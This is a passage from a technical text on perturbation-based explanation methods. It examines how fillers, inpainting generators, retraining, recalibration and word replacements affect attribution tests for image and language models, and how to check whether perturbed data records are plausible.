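Chang and colleagues compared six fillers on ResNet. When they removed random pixels from 1,000 photographs, the network gave the correct class a higher probability after either of two trained generators had filled the gaps than after filling with the average colour, blur or noise. They then tested the explanations on 50,000 photographs by cropping each image to the smallest rectangle around the highlighted pixels, enlarging the crop and running the network on it. The score is

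log(share of the image in the crop, at least 5%) − log(probability of the class)

so a small crop that the network still recognises gets a low, good score. The best generator scored −0.02, compared with 0.73 for noise, 0.77 for blur and 0.84 for the average colour.

But the same generator was the worst of the six fillers at locating the whole object, with an error rate of 57.0%. Filling each gap with the average of nearby pixels was the best, at 46.7%. Chang and colleagues reply that a network may need only a bird's head to recognise the bird, so an explanation needn't cover the whole animal. This is a fair point and a reason not to judge explanations by how well they match the outlines people draw.

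Generators have since improved. Lindl and colleagues combined LIME with LaMa, an inpainting network that handles large gaps well. On 100 photographs, the best version had an average crop score of −1.82, compared with −1.63 for ordinary LIME. They took the best of several crops for each photograph, so these scores aren't comparable with Chang and colleagues'. Each explanation took about 12 seconds instead of 4. Repeated runs also agreed slightly less, partly because the content LaMa puts in one region depends on which other regions are missing.

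Diffusion models, which create an image by gradually removing noise, can produce even more convincing content, but they are slow. LIME typically needs 1,000 altered images for one explanation, so Lindl and colleagues chose LaMa instead. Diffusion is more practical for testing a few specific changes. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) uses the diffusion model Stable Diffusion to remove or replace objects and backgrounds in drone photographs. It also lists medical studies that replace tumours or lesions with realistic healthy tissue.

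### When the generator restores the evidence

A good generator can recreate what the tester removed. In one of Lindl and colleagues' photographs, the removed region covered three rose hips except for a few pixels at their edges. LaMa used those pixels to paint the rose hips back in. The network would have received almost the original image, so the rose hips would have seemed unimportant.

To prevent this, Lindl and colleagues enlarged each region by a few pixels on every side before filling it. With eight extra pixels, LaMa replaced the rose hips with background and the network's confidence dropped sharply. Across the 100 photographs, however, three extra pixels gave the best crop scores, and eight gave worse scores than no enlargement. Enlarging a region also removes part of its neighbours, which may cause some of the measured effect.

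Standard measures of realism can miss cases where a generator restores the object it was meant to remove. Lindl and colleagues compared 10,000 photographs with altered versions of the same photographs, using the Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID compares the internal features that a network computes for two sets of images, and lower values mean the sets are more similar. LaMa scored 6.7, the region's average colour 30.5, and DeepFill, an older generator, 56.5. DeepFill's result shows that a generator isn't automatically more realistic than a flat patch. But because the altered images were compared with their own originals, a generator that restored every removed object perfectly would have had an excellent score.

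When a generator fills in a removed region, it can put back the evidence the network uses. Picard and colleagues describe a network that recognises a husky by the snow behind it. If a tester removes the snow, the generator fills the gap with more snow to match the dog and the rest of the scene. The prediction doesn't change, so the snow seems irrelevant. If the tester removes the dog instead, the generator may fill that gap with snow too, which adds to the evidence the network uses. Picard and colleagues also show two very different masks that led a diffusion model to produce nearly the same picture, so two different explanations would get similar deletion scores.

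The generator correctly fills in snow, because snow is the most plausible background for the rest of the picture. But this keeps the replacement close to the original, as the second reading did in conditional draws for the boiler sensors. A tester who suspects that the network relies on snow should choose the replacement deliberately, for example by prompting the generator for grass. The resulting image is less typical of husky photographs but tests the suspicion directly.

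In *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs*, Popescu, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2021) suggest filling regions from a knockoff image, the image equivalent of the knockoff columns described earlier. A knockoff should fit the data but resemble the original as little as possible. They tested this on handwritten digits with two generators that compress each image into a short list of numbers. A list of five gave the best balance between differing from the original and still being recognisable, while the generator with a list of 16 overfitted. Even the better knockoffs often looked like a typical example of the same digit, which could preserve evidence, or like a different digit, which could add false evidence. Generating good knockoffs of ordinary photographs would be much harder.

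Cohen and colleagues deliberately replace parts of the image with evidence for another class. To judge an attribution method, they erase the 10% to 50% of the image that the method ranks highest and have Stable Diffusion fill the gap, prompted with the name of the network's second most likely class. The method gets credit only if the network switches to that class, so a random switch to an unrelated class such as "jigsaw puzzle" no longer counts as a success. They also reduce the credit if the new prediction seems to depend on parts of the image that should not have affected it.

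This separated real methods from random rankings better than the ordinary fillers did for all three convolutional networks, and about as well as blur did for a vision transformer. The 22 participants in a study usually preferred the maps that the new score ranked highest, but people can prefer a map that misdescribes the network. Unlike a removal test, which measures what the original content contributed, the score shows whether the highlighted region is a good place to insert another object. Cohen and colleagues stop at 50% because with larger gaps Stable Diffusion often just adds the new object to the scene.

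The procedure may also favour compact maps. Stable Diffusion fills scattered single pixels poorly, so Cohen and colleagues first average the scores over square patches. SmoothGrad ranked first for the convolutional networks with ordinary fillers, but methods such as GradCAM, which highlights broad, smooth areas, did better on the new score. Scattered filler may have helped SmoothGrad before, and averaging may now put it at a disadvantage. The generator also limits the test, since for ResNet-50 it could produce recognisable images for only 661 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

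### Retraining after removal

Instead of looking for a better filler, researchers can make the network familiar with a simple one. The best-known example is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", which *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposed as a way to compare attribution methods:

1. Use an attribution method to rank the pixels in every training and test image.
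2. Replace the highest-ranked share, such as 30%, with a constant colour.
3. Train a new network on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
5. Repeat for other shares and other attribution methods.

The new network was trained on images containing the filler, so a fall in accuracy is more likely to come from losing useful information. The training takes a lot of computation, because the benchmark trains five networks for each method and each share to average out random variation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) trained only three, but eight methods and five shares still required 120 training runs. That was too many for ImageNet, so the comparison used CIFAR-10, which has much smaller images.

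If accuracy doesn't fall, the result is hard to interpret. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10 and found that, for integrated gradients and two other methods, accuracy held up until 70% of the pixels were removed. Those methods may have chosen unimportant pixels, or they may have chosen pixels that the original network relied on, while the new network learned to use neighbouring pixels instead. As the ROAR paper notes, if several features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed.

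This makes ROAR give better scores to smooth maps, which remove whole areas and leave no informative neighbours. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, smoothing alone raised one method's performance to that of the best methods. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds a persistent bias towards blurry maps in both ROAR and a related test called ROAD. The shape of the removed area can also reveal the image's class. If a method always removes the goldfish exactly, it leaves a goldfish-shaped hole, which the new network can learn to recognise.

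Like other retraining tests, ROAR measures the retrained networks, so it is a poor way to check an explanation of a network already in use.

### Training once on perturbed images

Brocki and Chung (2023), in *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks*, train a single network that can handle missing pixels. They alter about half the batches of training images. For ImageNet, they draw a rate between 0% and 30% for each altered batch and set that share of randomly chosen pixels to zero. They also black out small squares, up to 10 pixels wide, at random positions. Because no attribution method influences the choice of pixels, the same network can test every method, and the shape of the missing area contains no clue to the class.

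The training slightly reduced the networks' accuracy on intact images, from 93.0% to 92.7% on CIFAR-10, from 76.2% to 74.7% on ImageNet and from 83.5% to 81.5% on Food101, a collection of food photographs.

To compare attribution methods, Brocki and Chung replaced pixels in order of importance, then did the same in reverse order, and measured the area between the two curves. A random ranking gives zero. These are some of the results on Food101:

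| Attribution method | Ordinary network | Network trained on perturbed images |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, with positive and negative scores | 11.6 | 67.7 |
| SmoothGrad × input, with positive and negative scores | 30.3 | 69.4 |
| Squared SmoothGrad, with positive scores only | 31.2 | 31.3 |

On the ordinary network, squared SmoothGrad ranked first, although it can't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. On the new network, the methods that make this distinction did much better. Removing evidence against a class should raise the class's score. It did in the new network, but in the ordinary network the score fell immediately, probably because the damage from the black pixels hid the effect.

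A better test may not be the only reason for the larger areas. Training also changed the network's gradients, so the attribution methods may describe the new network more accurately than they described the old one. This doesn't matter if developers deploy the new network, because the explanations and the test both apply to the network people use. If they don't, the results may not apply to the original network, as with the network that Jain and colleagues retrained.

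### Recalibrating the predictions

Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, leave the network's weights alone and correct its confidence. A network is well calibrated if, among all the predictions it makes with 80% confidence, about 80% are right. Networks often become badly calibrated when part of the input is missing. Decker and colleagues prove that this affects the measured importance of a set of features. If importance is the reduction in the network's average loss when it sees those features, then

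importance = information in the output about the correct class + bias from the filler − calibration error

The bias from the filler measures how far the network's output is from the overall class frequencies when the whole input is replaced. A network may therefore extract useful information from a region but still score low for it because its probabilities are too extreme.

Their method, ReCalX, divides the network's raw class scores by a number T, called the temperature, before converting them into probabilities. A temperature above 1 makes the network less confident, and one below 1 makes it more confident. The procedure is:

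1. Sort perturbations into ten levels by the share of the input they replace (0–10%, 10–20% and so on).
2. Take 200 labelled images that were not used for training, and make 10 perturbed versions of each at every level.
3. For each level, find the temperature that gives the correct classes the highest probabilities, as measured by the usual training loss.
4. When calculating an explanation, use the temperature for the share of the image that is missing.

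With black filler, ReCalX reduced ResNet-50's worst calibration error across the levels from 0.418 to 0.013, and a vision transformer's from 0.262 to 0.008. The standard practice of choosing a single temperature on intact images raised the transformer's worst error to 0.306. ReCalX also made the explanations less sensitive to tiny changes in the images. In a retraining test on a table of electricity data, removing the three highest-ranked features raised the loss by 33% with the recalibrated ranking and 24% with the original one.

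Decker and colleagues also give a guarantee for individual explanations, but it is too weak to be useful. It limits the average squared difference from a perfectly calibrated explanation to twice the worst calibration error plus √(8 log(1/δ)), where δ is the chance that the limit fails. For 95% certainty, the second term alone is 4.9. Shapley values for a probability lie between −1 and 1, so their squared difference can never exceed 4. The evidence for ReCalX therefore comes from the experiments, some of which are also weak. *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (2025), an earlier paper by the same researchers, reports that recalibrated explanations agree better with the regions people consider important. But a correct explanation would not match those regions if the network relied on something else, such as the snow in pictures of huskies.

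Of the three remedies, ReCalX stays closest to the original network. It divides all the scores for an input by the same number, which doesn't change their order, so the recalibrated network predicts the same class as the original for every input, perturbed or not. It therefore can't correct a wrong class. If black squares make a network predict a crossword puzzle, the recalibrated network still predicts a crossword puzzle, but with a different confidence. The correction that Sridhar and colleagues proposed can change the predicted class, but it may hide a real effect.

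Recalibration can also create an effect that isn't in the raw scores. Suppose a two-class network's scores differ by 4, both for the intact image and with half of it missing. With a temperature of 1, the probability of the higher-scoring class is 0.98 in both cases. If ReCalX uses a temperature of 1 for the intact image and 2 for the half-empty one, the probability falls from 0.98 to 0.88, even though the scores still differ by 4. This correction is reasonable if the tester wants to know how much confidence the remaining pixels justify. A tester who wants to know how the original network responds should also report the uncorrected outputs.

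## Replacing words in text

A tester can make a pixel slightly darker but cannot change a word gradually in the same way. Language models split text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and convert each token into a long list of numbers called its embedding. They calculate everything else from these embeddings.

To remove "not" from the review "The film was not bad", a tester has five main options:

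| Method | What the network receives | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the word | "The film was bad" | Later words move up one position |
| Zero the embedding | A list of zeros in place of "not" | No real token has this embedding |
| Insert a mask token | A special symbol that stands for a missing word | Many models never had this symbol in training |
| Block attention | The whole review, but no other word can draw on "not" | The word positions have a gap |
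| Substitute plausible words | "The film was very bad", "The film was pretty bad" and so on | The new text may mean something else |

*Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) blocks attention to a word rather than deleting it, because deletion shifts the positions of the other words and requires tokenizing the text again. The block has to cover every layer and every later position, or other tokens pick up information from the hidden word and pass it on.

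### How the random seed gets into an explanation

ROAR, the retraining test for images, was motivated by the argument that testers can't tell whether a prediction changed because the input lost information or because it looked strange. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) consider this argument too weak. They reason that for a single trained network, replacing the word clearly caused the output to change. Training on such replacements might change the response, but it would also produce a different network.

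Hase and colleagues argue that readers expect an explanation to show what the network learned from its data. But if training never included the replacement, the network's response depends largely on other things, such as the random starting weights, the order of the training examples and the developer's design choices. They call the resulting explanation "socially misaligned" because it conveys a different kind of information from what people expect.

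Their example is a network trained on a dictionary of words labeled by sentiment to classify single words as positive or negative. To explain a prediction, the tester replaces the word with a mask token. The mask token is then the whole input, so the network receives the same input whichever word the tester removed. The dictionary contains no mask token, so the training data didn't determine the network's output for it.

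Suppose the network gives "excellent" a 0.98 probability of being positive and gives the mask token 0.90. The measured effect of removing "excellent" is then 0.08. A network trained from another random seed might classify every word in the dictionary identically but give the mask token 0.20, which makes the effect 0.78. The mask token's arbitrary probability also affects the result for every other word.

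The example slightly oversimplifies the case of BERT, the language model that Hase and colleagues have in mind. BERT saw many mask tokens when it first learned English by predicting the words they hid. But developers add the layer that judges sentiment afterwards, and they train it only on complete text.

### Comparing five replacements

Hase and colleagues tested the five methods on BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model. They used two tasks: judging whether a sentence from a film review is positive (the SST-2 dataset), and judging whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither (SNLI). They trained each model on each task with ten random seeds, then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured accuracy. Since every method removed the same share of tokens, the researchers took a larger fall in accuracy as a sign that the input was further from the training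 data.

Blocking attention and inserting mask tokens were the two best methods. BERT's accuracy at classifying film reviews was up to 10.45 percentage points lower with zero embeddings than with mask tokens. On the same task, RoBERTa's accuracy was up to 4.72 points lower with deleted tokens than with blocked attention. The good result for mask tokens is unsurprising, since both models were trained with them.

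In the fifth method, Hase and colleagues had BERT or RoBERTa propose words for the gaps, drew ten versions of each text and combined the predictions. This was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method, which is surprising because it should have produced the most natural inputs.

Accuracy is an imperfect measure of realism. If "terrible" is removed from "The acting was terrible", BERT may well replace it with "great". A good classifier should then predict "positive", but the experiment counts that as an error because the original review was negative. A fluent substitute can give the classifier false information, which Li and Janson call spoofing, whereas a mask token leaves it with less information. BERT has to generate more of the text as more words are removed.

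The comparison was also uneven. For the other four methods, Hase and colleagues removed ten different random sets of tokens from each text and took a majority vote over the ten predictions. Generating words was more than ten times slower, so that method got only one random set, which is a large handicap. Even with 80% of the tokens missing from each copy, ten copies together contain about 89% of the tokens. If each copy had an independent 70% chance of the right answer on a two-class task, the vote would be right about 90% of the time. Copies of one text aren't independent, so the real advantage was smaller, but it could explain much of the gap. This makes the experiment weak evidence against substituting words.

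It also supports the argument about seeds only indirectly. A fall in accuracy suggests that the inputs are unlike those the network was trained on, but it doesn't measure how much explanations vary between seeds.

### Training on incomplete text

Hase and colleagues' remedy, Counterfactual Training, exposes the network to the replacement during training. For every example in a training batch, the developer adds a copy with the same label that keeps only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens, chosen at random. The network learns to predict the label as well as it can from the remaining tokens.

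This raised accuracy on incomplete text by up to 22.9 points and almost removed the differences between replacement methods, though zero embeddings were still 2.23 points behind blocked attention with 80% of the tokens missing. Accuracy on complete text fell slightly, by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. The changes ranged from a slight gain on a fact-checking task to a loss of about 1.5 points on a task about medical evidence.

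The training also changed the apparent quality of explanations. In a deletion test on yes-or-no questions about short passages, the best explanations from a random search lowered an ordinary network's confidence by 56 points, but a retrained network's by only 32. Hase and colleagues conclude that ordinary networks are easier to "explain" because a search can find odd fragments of text that push their confidence to an extreme. Part of the difference may instead arise because the retrained networks learned to use more of the redundant evidence in a passage.

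As with the retrained image classifiers, the results describe the new network, not the original. They also give little importance to a word that can be predicted from the others, as conditional draws do, because the network learns to use whatever words remain. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) develops the same idea, fine-tuning models on masked text and then using a statistical test to check that masked inputs are no longer out-of-distribution.

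### When the model puts the same word back

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, examined word substitution more closely. The method they tested, input marginalization, hides one word, asks BERT for likely replacements and averages the classifier's output over them:

average output = Σ (probability of replacement w) × f(text with w in the gap)

When BERT proposes replacements for a hidden word, the original word is usually among them, often with a very high probability. For the sentence "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997 when that word is hidden. Suppose BERT gives the original word a probability of 0.98, and the classifier's output would fall from 0.9 to 0.1 with any other word. The average output, weighted by BERT's probabilities, is 0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.884, so the word seems to have an effect of 0.016,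 although replacing it with any other word would lower the output by 0.8.

A language model asked to replace a word often puts the same word back, just as an image generator may fill a gap in snow with more snow. This flaw is easier to measure in text. Across three datasets, BERT's first guess was the original word 49% to 65% of the time. When Pham and colleagues gave the classifier's last layer random weights, the scores of highly predictable words stayed near zero, so those scores carry almost no information about the classifier.

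An earlier study found that input marginalization, which replaces words with BERT's suggestions, beat simpler methods. Pham and colleagues traced this result to the study's test, which replaced words in the same way. They compared two tests on film reviews, and each favoured the method that changed the text as the test did. When the test used BERT's replacements, input marginalization scored 0.492 and plain deletion 0.507, where lower is better. When the test deleted words, input marginalization scored 0.473 and deletion 0.424.

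They then ran tests without this bias. When they retrained the classifier on text without the highest-ranked words, deletion did slightly better in one of six comparisons, and the other differences were small enough to be due to chance. Deletion also agreed better with the words people had marked as important, though people may mark words the classifier doesn't use.

One reason deletion holds up is that a single missing word rarely makes text very strange. The next table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the classifiers lost:

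| Change to the text | Film reviews | Sentence pairs | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word deleted | 3.5 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| One word replaced by BERT | 2.2 | 4.9 | 0.2 |
| About half the words deleted, as in LIME | 16.4 | 25.7 | 17.9 |

Realistic replacements help more when half the words are removed. When Pham and colleagues used BERT to fill the gaps in LIME's altered texts, the resulting word rankings did slightly but consistently better in retraining tests, though they matched people's judgments no better. A tester who removes one word at a time can therefore usually just delete it, provided that the deletion doesn't reverse the meaning, as deleting "not" does.

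### Large language models

BERT is small and old, and today's large language models learn differently. Most are trained to predict the next token, so they have no practice at filling gaps. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, tested two versions of Google's Gemma-2b. One was a general version that follows instructions, and the other was fine-tuned to classify film reviews. They altered the highest-ranked words in each review and counted the result as OOD if it was less probable than 99% of the original sentences. The ranges cover three ways of ranking the words:

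| Replacement | OOD, general version | OOD, fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 20–81% | 0.3–2.3% |
| Token for an unknown word | 97–99.8% | 0.6–1.8% |
| Mask token | 93–99% | 0–0.5% |
| Blocked attention | 63–81% | 0–0.1% |
| Words written by another language model | 1–11% | 0.4–2.0% |

Mask tokens were among the best replacements for BERT but among the worst for the general version of Gemma, so advice about which replacement to use doesn't carry over from one kind of model to another.

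Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh conclude that the fine-tuned version handles altered text much better. But its failure rates are suspiciously low. By definition, about 1% of the original sentences fail the test, yet at most 0.5% of sentences with mask tokens failed it. Fine-tuning a model as a classifier can damage its ability to judge how probable a text is, so the test may no longer work on this version.

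To compare attribution methods, a second model tries to change the prediction by rewriting the 10% of words each method ranks highest, then 20%, and so on up to 50%. The best method is the one whose ranking lets the model change the prediction by rewriting the fewest words. Three rewriting models ranked the methods consistently, while other replacements gave quite different rankings. For the fine-tuned classifier, integrated gradients and KernelSHAP did about as badly as choosing words at random. But because the rewrites are meant to change the prediction, this test partly measures where new evidence fits best, as does inserting a new object into a photograph.

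A more recent comparison shows how much can depend on the filler. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) introduced three gradient-based methods for ranking tokens and tested them on six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. They replaced the 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens that each method ranked highest, once with zero embeddings and once with the padding tokens that normally fill out short texts, and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next word fell.

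For the LLaMA and Qwen models, the new methods outperformed the older ones whether tokens were replaced with zeros or padding. Results for the Gemma models depended more on the replacement. On story passages, removing the tokens chosen by gradient × input lowered the smaller Gemma model's score by 1.56 with zeros, compared with 0.69 for integrated gradients. With padding, the drops were nearly equal, at 0.80 and 0.81. For the larger Gemma model on translation, integrated gradients came out ahead with zeros but behind with padding.

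Liu and colleagues consider their main conclusion robust because one of their methods came first or tied for first in all 12 tests with padding. But first place means little in the story test on the smaller Gemma model, where all five methods scored 0.80 or 0.81 and random tokens scored 0.63.

Padding isn't neutral either. Developers usually block attention to padding tokens, but Liu and colleagues left it on, so the models processed tokens they normally ignore. In Qwen, the padding token also marks the end of a text, so placing it mid-sentence falsely signals that the document has ended.

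There is no standard replacement for a removed word. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) replaced words in questions with padding tokens, and *DMDIntel* (2026) replaced them with blank spaces. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses mask tokens and states that they don't make the input out-of-distribution, but the results for Gemma show that this claim needs checking for each model. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) gives the safest advice, which is to compare methods only under identical perturbations, because the results depend on how the tester removes a token.

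The strongest models are mostly closed, so an outside tester can't zero their embeddings or block their attention. In *RoPE-LIME*, Picov and Goru (2026) ask the closed model for an answer once, then mask parts of the question and measure the probability that a smaller open model assigns to that answer. On 50 general-knowledge questions, their rankings matched hand-labelled important words somewhat better than chance (an AUC of 0.56), while a method that repeatedly queried the closed model scored 0.43. This saves money, but it measures the sensitivity of the smaller model, and the closed model may have relied on different words.

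### Adding noise to embeddings

Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Noiser*, avoid removing words altogether. Their method adds random noise to the embeddings, with a limit on its size:

1. Draw a random list of numbers, n, as long as an embedding.
2. For each token, search for the largest multiple k·n that can be added to its embedding without changing the model's prediction.
3. Take the smallest of these values of k, which belongs to the most fragile token.
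4. Add noise of that size to one token at a time. The token's score is the fall in the probability of the original prediction.

Noiser repeats this with ten lists of noise for more consistent results. The tests covered six models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters and three tasks: completing facts, linking related words and continuing biographies. On a scale where a random ranking scores zero, Noiser averaged 1.81, 5.07 and 5.58 on these tasks. The best of nine other methods averaged 0.59, 3.01 and 3.67.

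However, the test probably favours Noiser, because it evaluates a ranking by randomly masking parts of each embedding in proportion to the token's score, which is much closer to adding noise than to removing a word. A second test gave another large language model the highest-ranked half of the words and asked it to complete the fact. The model succeeded 45% of the time with Noiser's words and 51% with those chosen by occlusion.

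Ghasemi Madani and colleagues argue that the limit on the noise keeps inputs close to the training data, but an input can leave the prediction unchanged and still be implausible. A noisy embedding generally matches no word, and if the model is very sure of its answer, the search may allow a lot of noise before the answer changes. A tester can use a glucose meter's measurable error to decide how much noise to add, but embeddings have no such error because the software looks up the same numbers for a word every time. The realistic errors in text are misspellings, misheard words and bad translations, which a tester can insert directly.

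The paper reports that the limit with the smallest k always works best, but for both Gemma models, a simpler rule that scales the noise by its expected length scored higher (1.72 against 1.44, and 2.79 against 2.18).

### Having a language model write the variants

*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) aims to improve LIME, which normally deletes random words, by having a large language model write fluent variants of the text instead. For each text, Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes 20 variants. Each variant has its own list of words to replace, and all other words must stay the same. The replacements are meant to preserve the classifier's prediction in half of the variants and change it in the other half. The method then fits LIME's usual linear model, giving more weight to variants that resemble the original.

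An earlier method, LLiMe, lets a language model paraphrase the whole text freely. A paraphrase may change the grammar, tone and vocabulary at once, so the tester can't tell which change affected the prediction. LLiMe also failed to produce valid explanations for 86% of the hate-speech examples, probably because safety filters blocked the paraphrases.

Mihaila and colleagues tested the methods on BERT classifiers with 50 short texts from each of three datasets. The scores are AUCs for ranking the words that people marked as important above the rest, so 0.5 is chance:

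| Method | Film reviews | Hate speech | Grammatical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME with deletion | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | **0.681** | **0.627** | **0.598** |

The paper reports that LIME-LLM improves on LIME by 34% to 135%, but LIME's scores look wrong. Two of them are so far below chance that reversing the rankings would give 0.664 and 0.745, better than LIME-LLM. The software may have explained the same class for every text in a dataset: "positive" for film reviews, "not hateful" for hate speech and "grammatical" for the grammar texts. The texts in the last two datasets were all hateful or all ungrammatical, so this would reverse their rankings. The film reviews were half positive and half negative, which would give a score near 0.5. This explanation is only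 an inference from the scores. The comparison with integrated gradients is safer, and there LIME-LLM leads by 0.016 to 0.058, on 50 texts per dataset. When GPT-4.1 wrote the variants, LIME-LLM scored lower than integrated gradients on film reviews and hate speech.

LIME-LLM's agreement with people may also come partly from its design. It favors replacing words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words, and it gives the language model that writes the variants a target classification. Suppose a classifier has learned to rate a review as positive whenever it names a certain actor. A language model asked to make the review negative will change "wonderful" and probably keep the actor's name. With only 20 variants of a sentence that may have 20 words, the test could easily miss the name's effect.

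Each variant usually replaces several words, so credit spreads over whole phrases. Integrated gradients did better than LIME-LLM on film reviews and hate speech under a second score that penalises wrongly highlighted words more heavily. Replacing one word can also change how a remaining word affects the text. In "The film was not bad", "not" makes the review more positive, but changing "bad" to "good" means the same "not" makes it negative. A linear model gives "not" a single weight, so it can't represent both effects.

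Speed is now less of a problem. Claude wrote all 20 variants in one request, and the 150 explanations took 58 minutes, compared with 11 hours for LLiMe. That is fast enough for examining individual predictions, but still slow for testing thousands of texts.

A tester who suspects that a particular word affects the output can write the replacements by hand and control exactly what changes. To find out whether a hiring model responds to an applicant's gender, the tester might change "Maria" to "Peter" in a reference letter. Every "she" and "her" has to change too, or the letter will contradict itself. Names can also suggest age, nationality and class, so the tester should try many pairs of names that are alike in these respects. The tester should also swap one woman's name for another's to see how much the output changes when the gender stays the same.

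## Testing whether perturbed inputs are plausible

A tester who changes "Maria" to "Peter" in one letter can reread it to make sure that no "she" remains. Nobody can reread 10,000 perturbed records, so most of the checking has to be automatic. This order puts the cheapest and clearest checks first:

| Check | What it finds | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ranges and hard constraints | Values and combinations that can't exist | Anything nobody wrote a rule for |
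| 2. Derived features | A total, ratio or code that contradicts its source | Contradictions between separate measurements |
| 3. Single-feature distributions | Values that are too common, too rare or too spread out | Impossible combinations |
| 4. Correlations | Broken links between pairs of features | A few bad records among many good ones |
| 5. Distance to real cases | Individual records far from any real one | Impossible records that lie close to real ones |
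| 6. A classifier | Differences in any combination of features | Rare faults |
| 7. Expert review | Conflicts with knowledge that isn't in the data | Small numerical faults |
| 8. The network's outputs | Absurd predictions | Extrapolations that look reasonable |

The tester should also run each check on real records that the network didn't see in training. If 1% of those fail, a 1% failure rate among the perturbed records is no cause for concern. Checks 3, 4 and 6 compare whole sets of records, so they need many records, each perturbed once. A thousand versions of one patient's record would differ from the general population however realistic they were. Records that simulate a fault, such as a broken sensor, should fail some of these checks.

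### Rules and derived features

A hard constraint is a rule that no real case can break. For example, the upper blood pressure reading must exceed the lower. *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?* (2024), a study of programs that generate artificial tables of data, measures violations in three ways: the share of records that break at least one rule, the share of rules that at least one record breaks, and the average share of rules broken per record. The first measure shows what share of a test's inputs are impossible. None of the standard generators in the study guaranteed that every record obeyed the rules.

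Derived features need their own check because a generator or a shuffle treats them as separate columns. Escudié, Barnes and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating quality in synthetic data generation for large tabular health datasets*, tested seven generators on a million records from Germany's cancer registries. Each record gives the diagnosis as a full code and as a shorter code that must match the beginning of the full one. One generator reproduced the frequencies of single values almost perfectly, yet the two codes disagreed in 93.48% of its records, and 7.97% of its records paired a diagnosis with the wrong sex. Its average error for pairs of values was still only 0.002, probably because the average covers a huge number of mostly rare pairs.

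Replacements can also pass a rule check because they vary too little. The output of a language model trained on only 10,000 of the records broke none of the rules, but it contained only 73% of the pairs of values in the real data. Replacements with so little variety may miss cases to which the network is sensitive.

The rules should come from knowledge of the subject as well as from the data. A table may contain neither men with breast cancer nor women with prostate cancer, but only the first group exists. Escudié and colleagues give this example, yet one of their rules rejects any age outside the range recorded for a diagnosis, so it could reject a rare but real patient.

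Researchers face the same choice between rules and data when they generate counterfactual explanations, which look for a small change to an input that would reverse the prediction. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) criticises methods that judge plausibility only by how densely real cases surround the new one, because experts can't add rules to these methods. But rules alone are also too weak, because a record can satisfy all of them and still be unlike anyone in the data.

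*Beyond the convexity assumption* (2025) found that discarding the records that break a rule was impractical for some generators, because more than half of their records broke at least one. Discarding records can also distort the sample, as Escudié and colleagues warn. Suppose half the patients in a table are men and 40% of the values in the pregnancy column are above zero. Shuffling the column gives pregnancies to 40% of the men. If the tester discards those records, men make up only 37.5% of the remaining sample. It is better to redraw the value for the same man until the record passes, and to report how many draws failed.

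### Why checking one value at a time fails

The third check is to compare each feature's histogram before and after the perturbation. *Generative Models and Statistical Validation* (Diefenbacher, Palacios Schweitzer and Kasieczka, 2026) points out that with enough records, any statistical test will find some difference between generated and real data. The size and location of the difference therefore matter more than whether it is statistically significant.

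Even perfect histograms say nothing about combinations. Suppose two features each have a standard normal distribution, and their correlation is 0.95. The records (2, 2) and (2, −2) look equally ordinary value by value, since every value lies two standard deviations from the mean. The Mahalanobis distance tells them apart. It measures how far a record x lies from the average record μ, allowing for the spread of each feature and the correlations between them:

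D = √((x − μ)ᵀS⁻¹(x − μ))

Here S is the covariance matrix of the real records. For two standardised features with correlation ρ, this becomes

D² = (x₁² − 2ρx₁x₂ + x₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

The two records give:

- **(2, 2):** D² = (4 − 7.6 + 4) / 0.0975 ≈ 4.1, so D ≈ 2.0.
- **(2, −2):** D² = (4 + 7.6 + 4) / 0.0975 = 160, so D ≈ 12.6.

About 13% of real records lie further out than (2, 2). For (2, −2) the share is about 2 in 10³⁵.

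Comparing correlations before and after the perturbation would reveal the problem if most records were like (2, −2), but not if only a few were. If the tester reverses the sign of the second feature in 1% of the records, both histograms stay the same and the correlation falls only from 0.95 to 0.93. A tester could easily dismiss this drop as noise, although many of the altered records are practically impossible.

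Some tests compare all the features at once. The maximum mean discrepancy uses a measure of similarity between two records, k:

MMD² = average k(real, real) + average k(perturbed, perturbed) − 2 × average k(real, perturbed)

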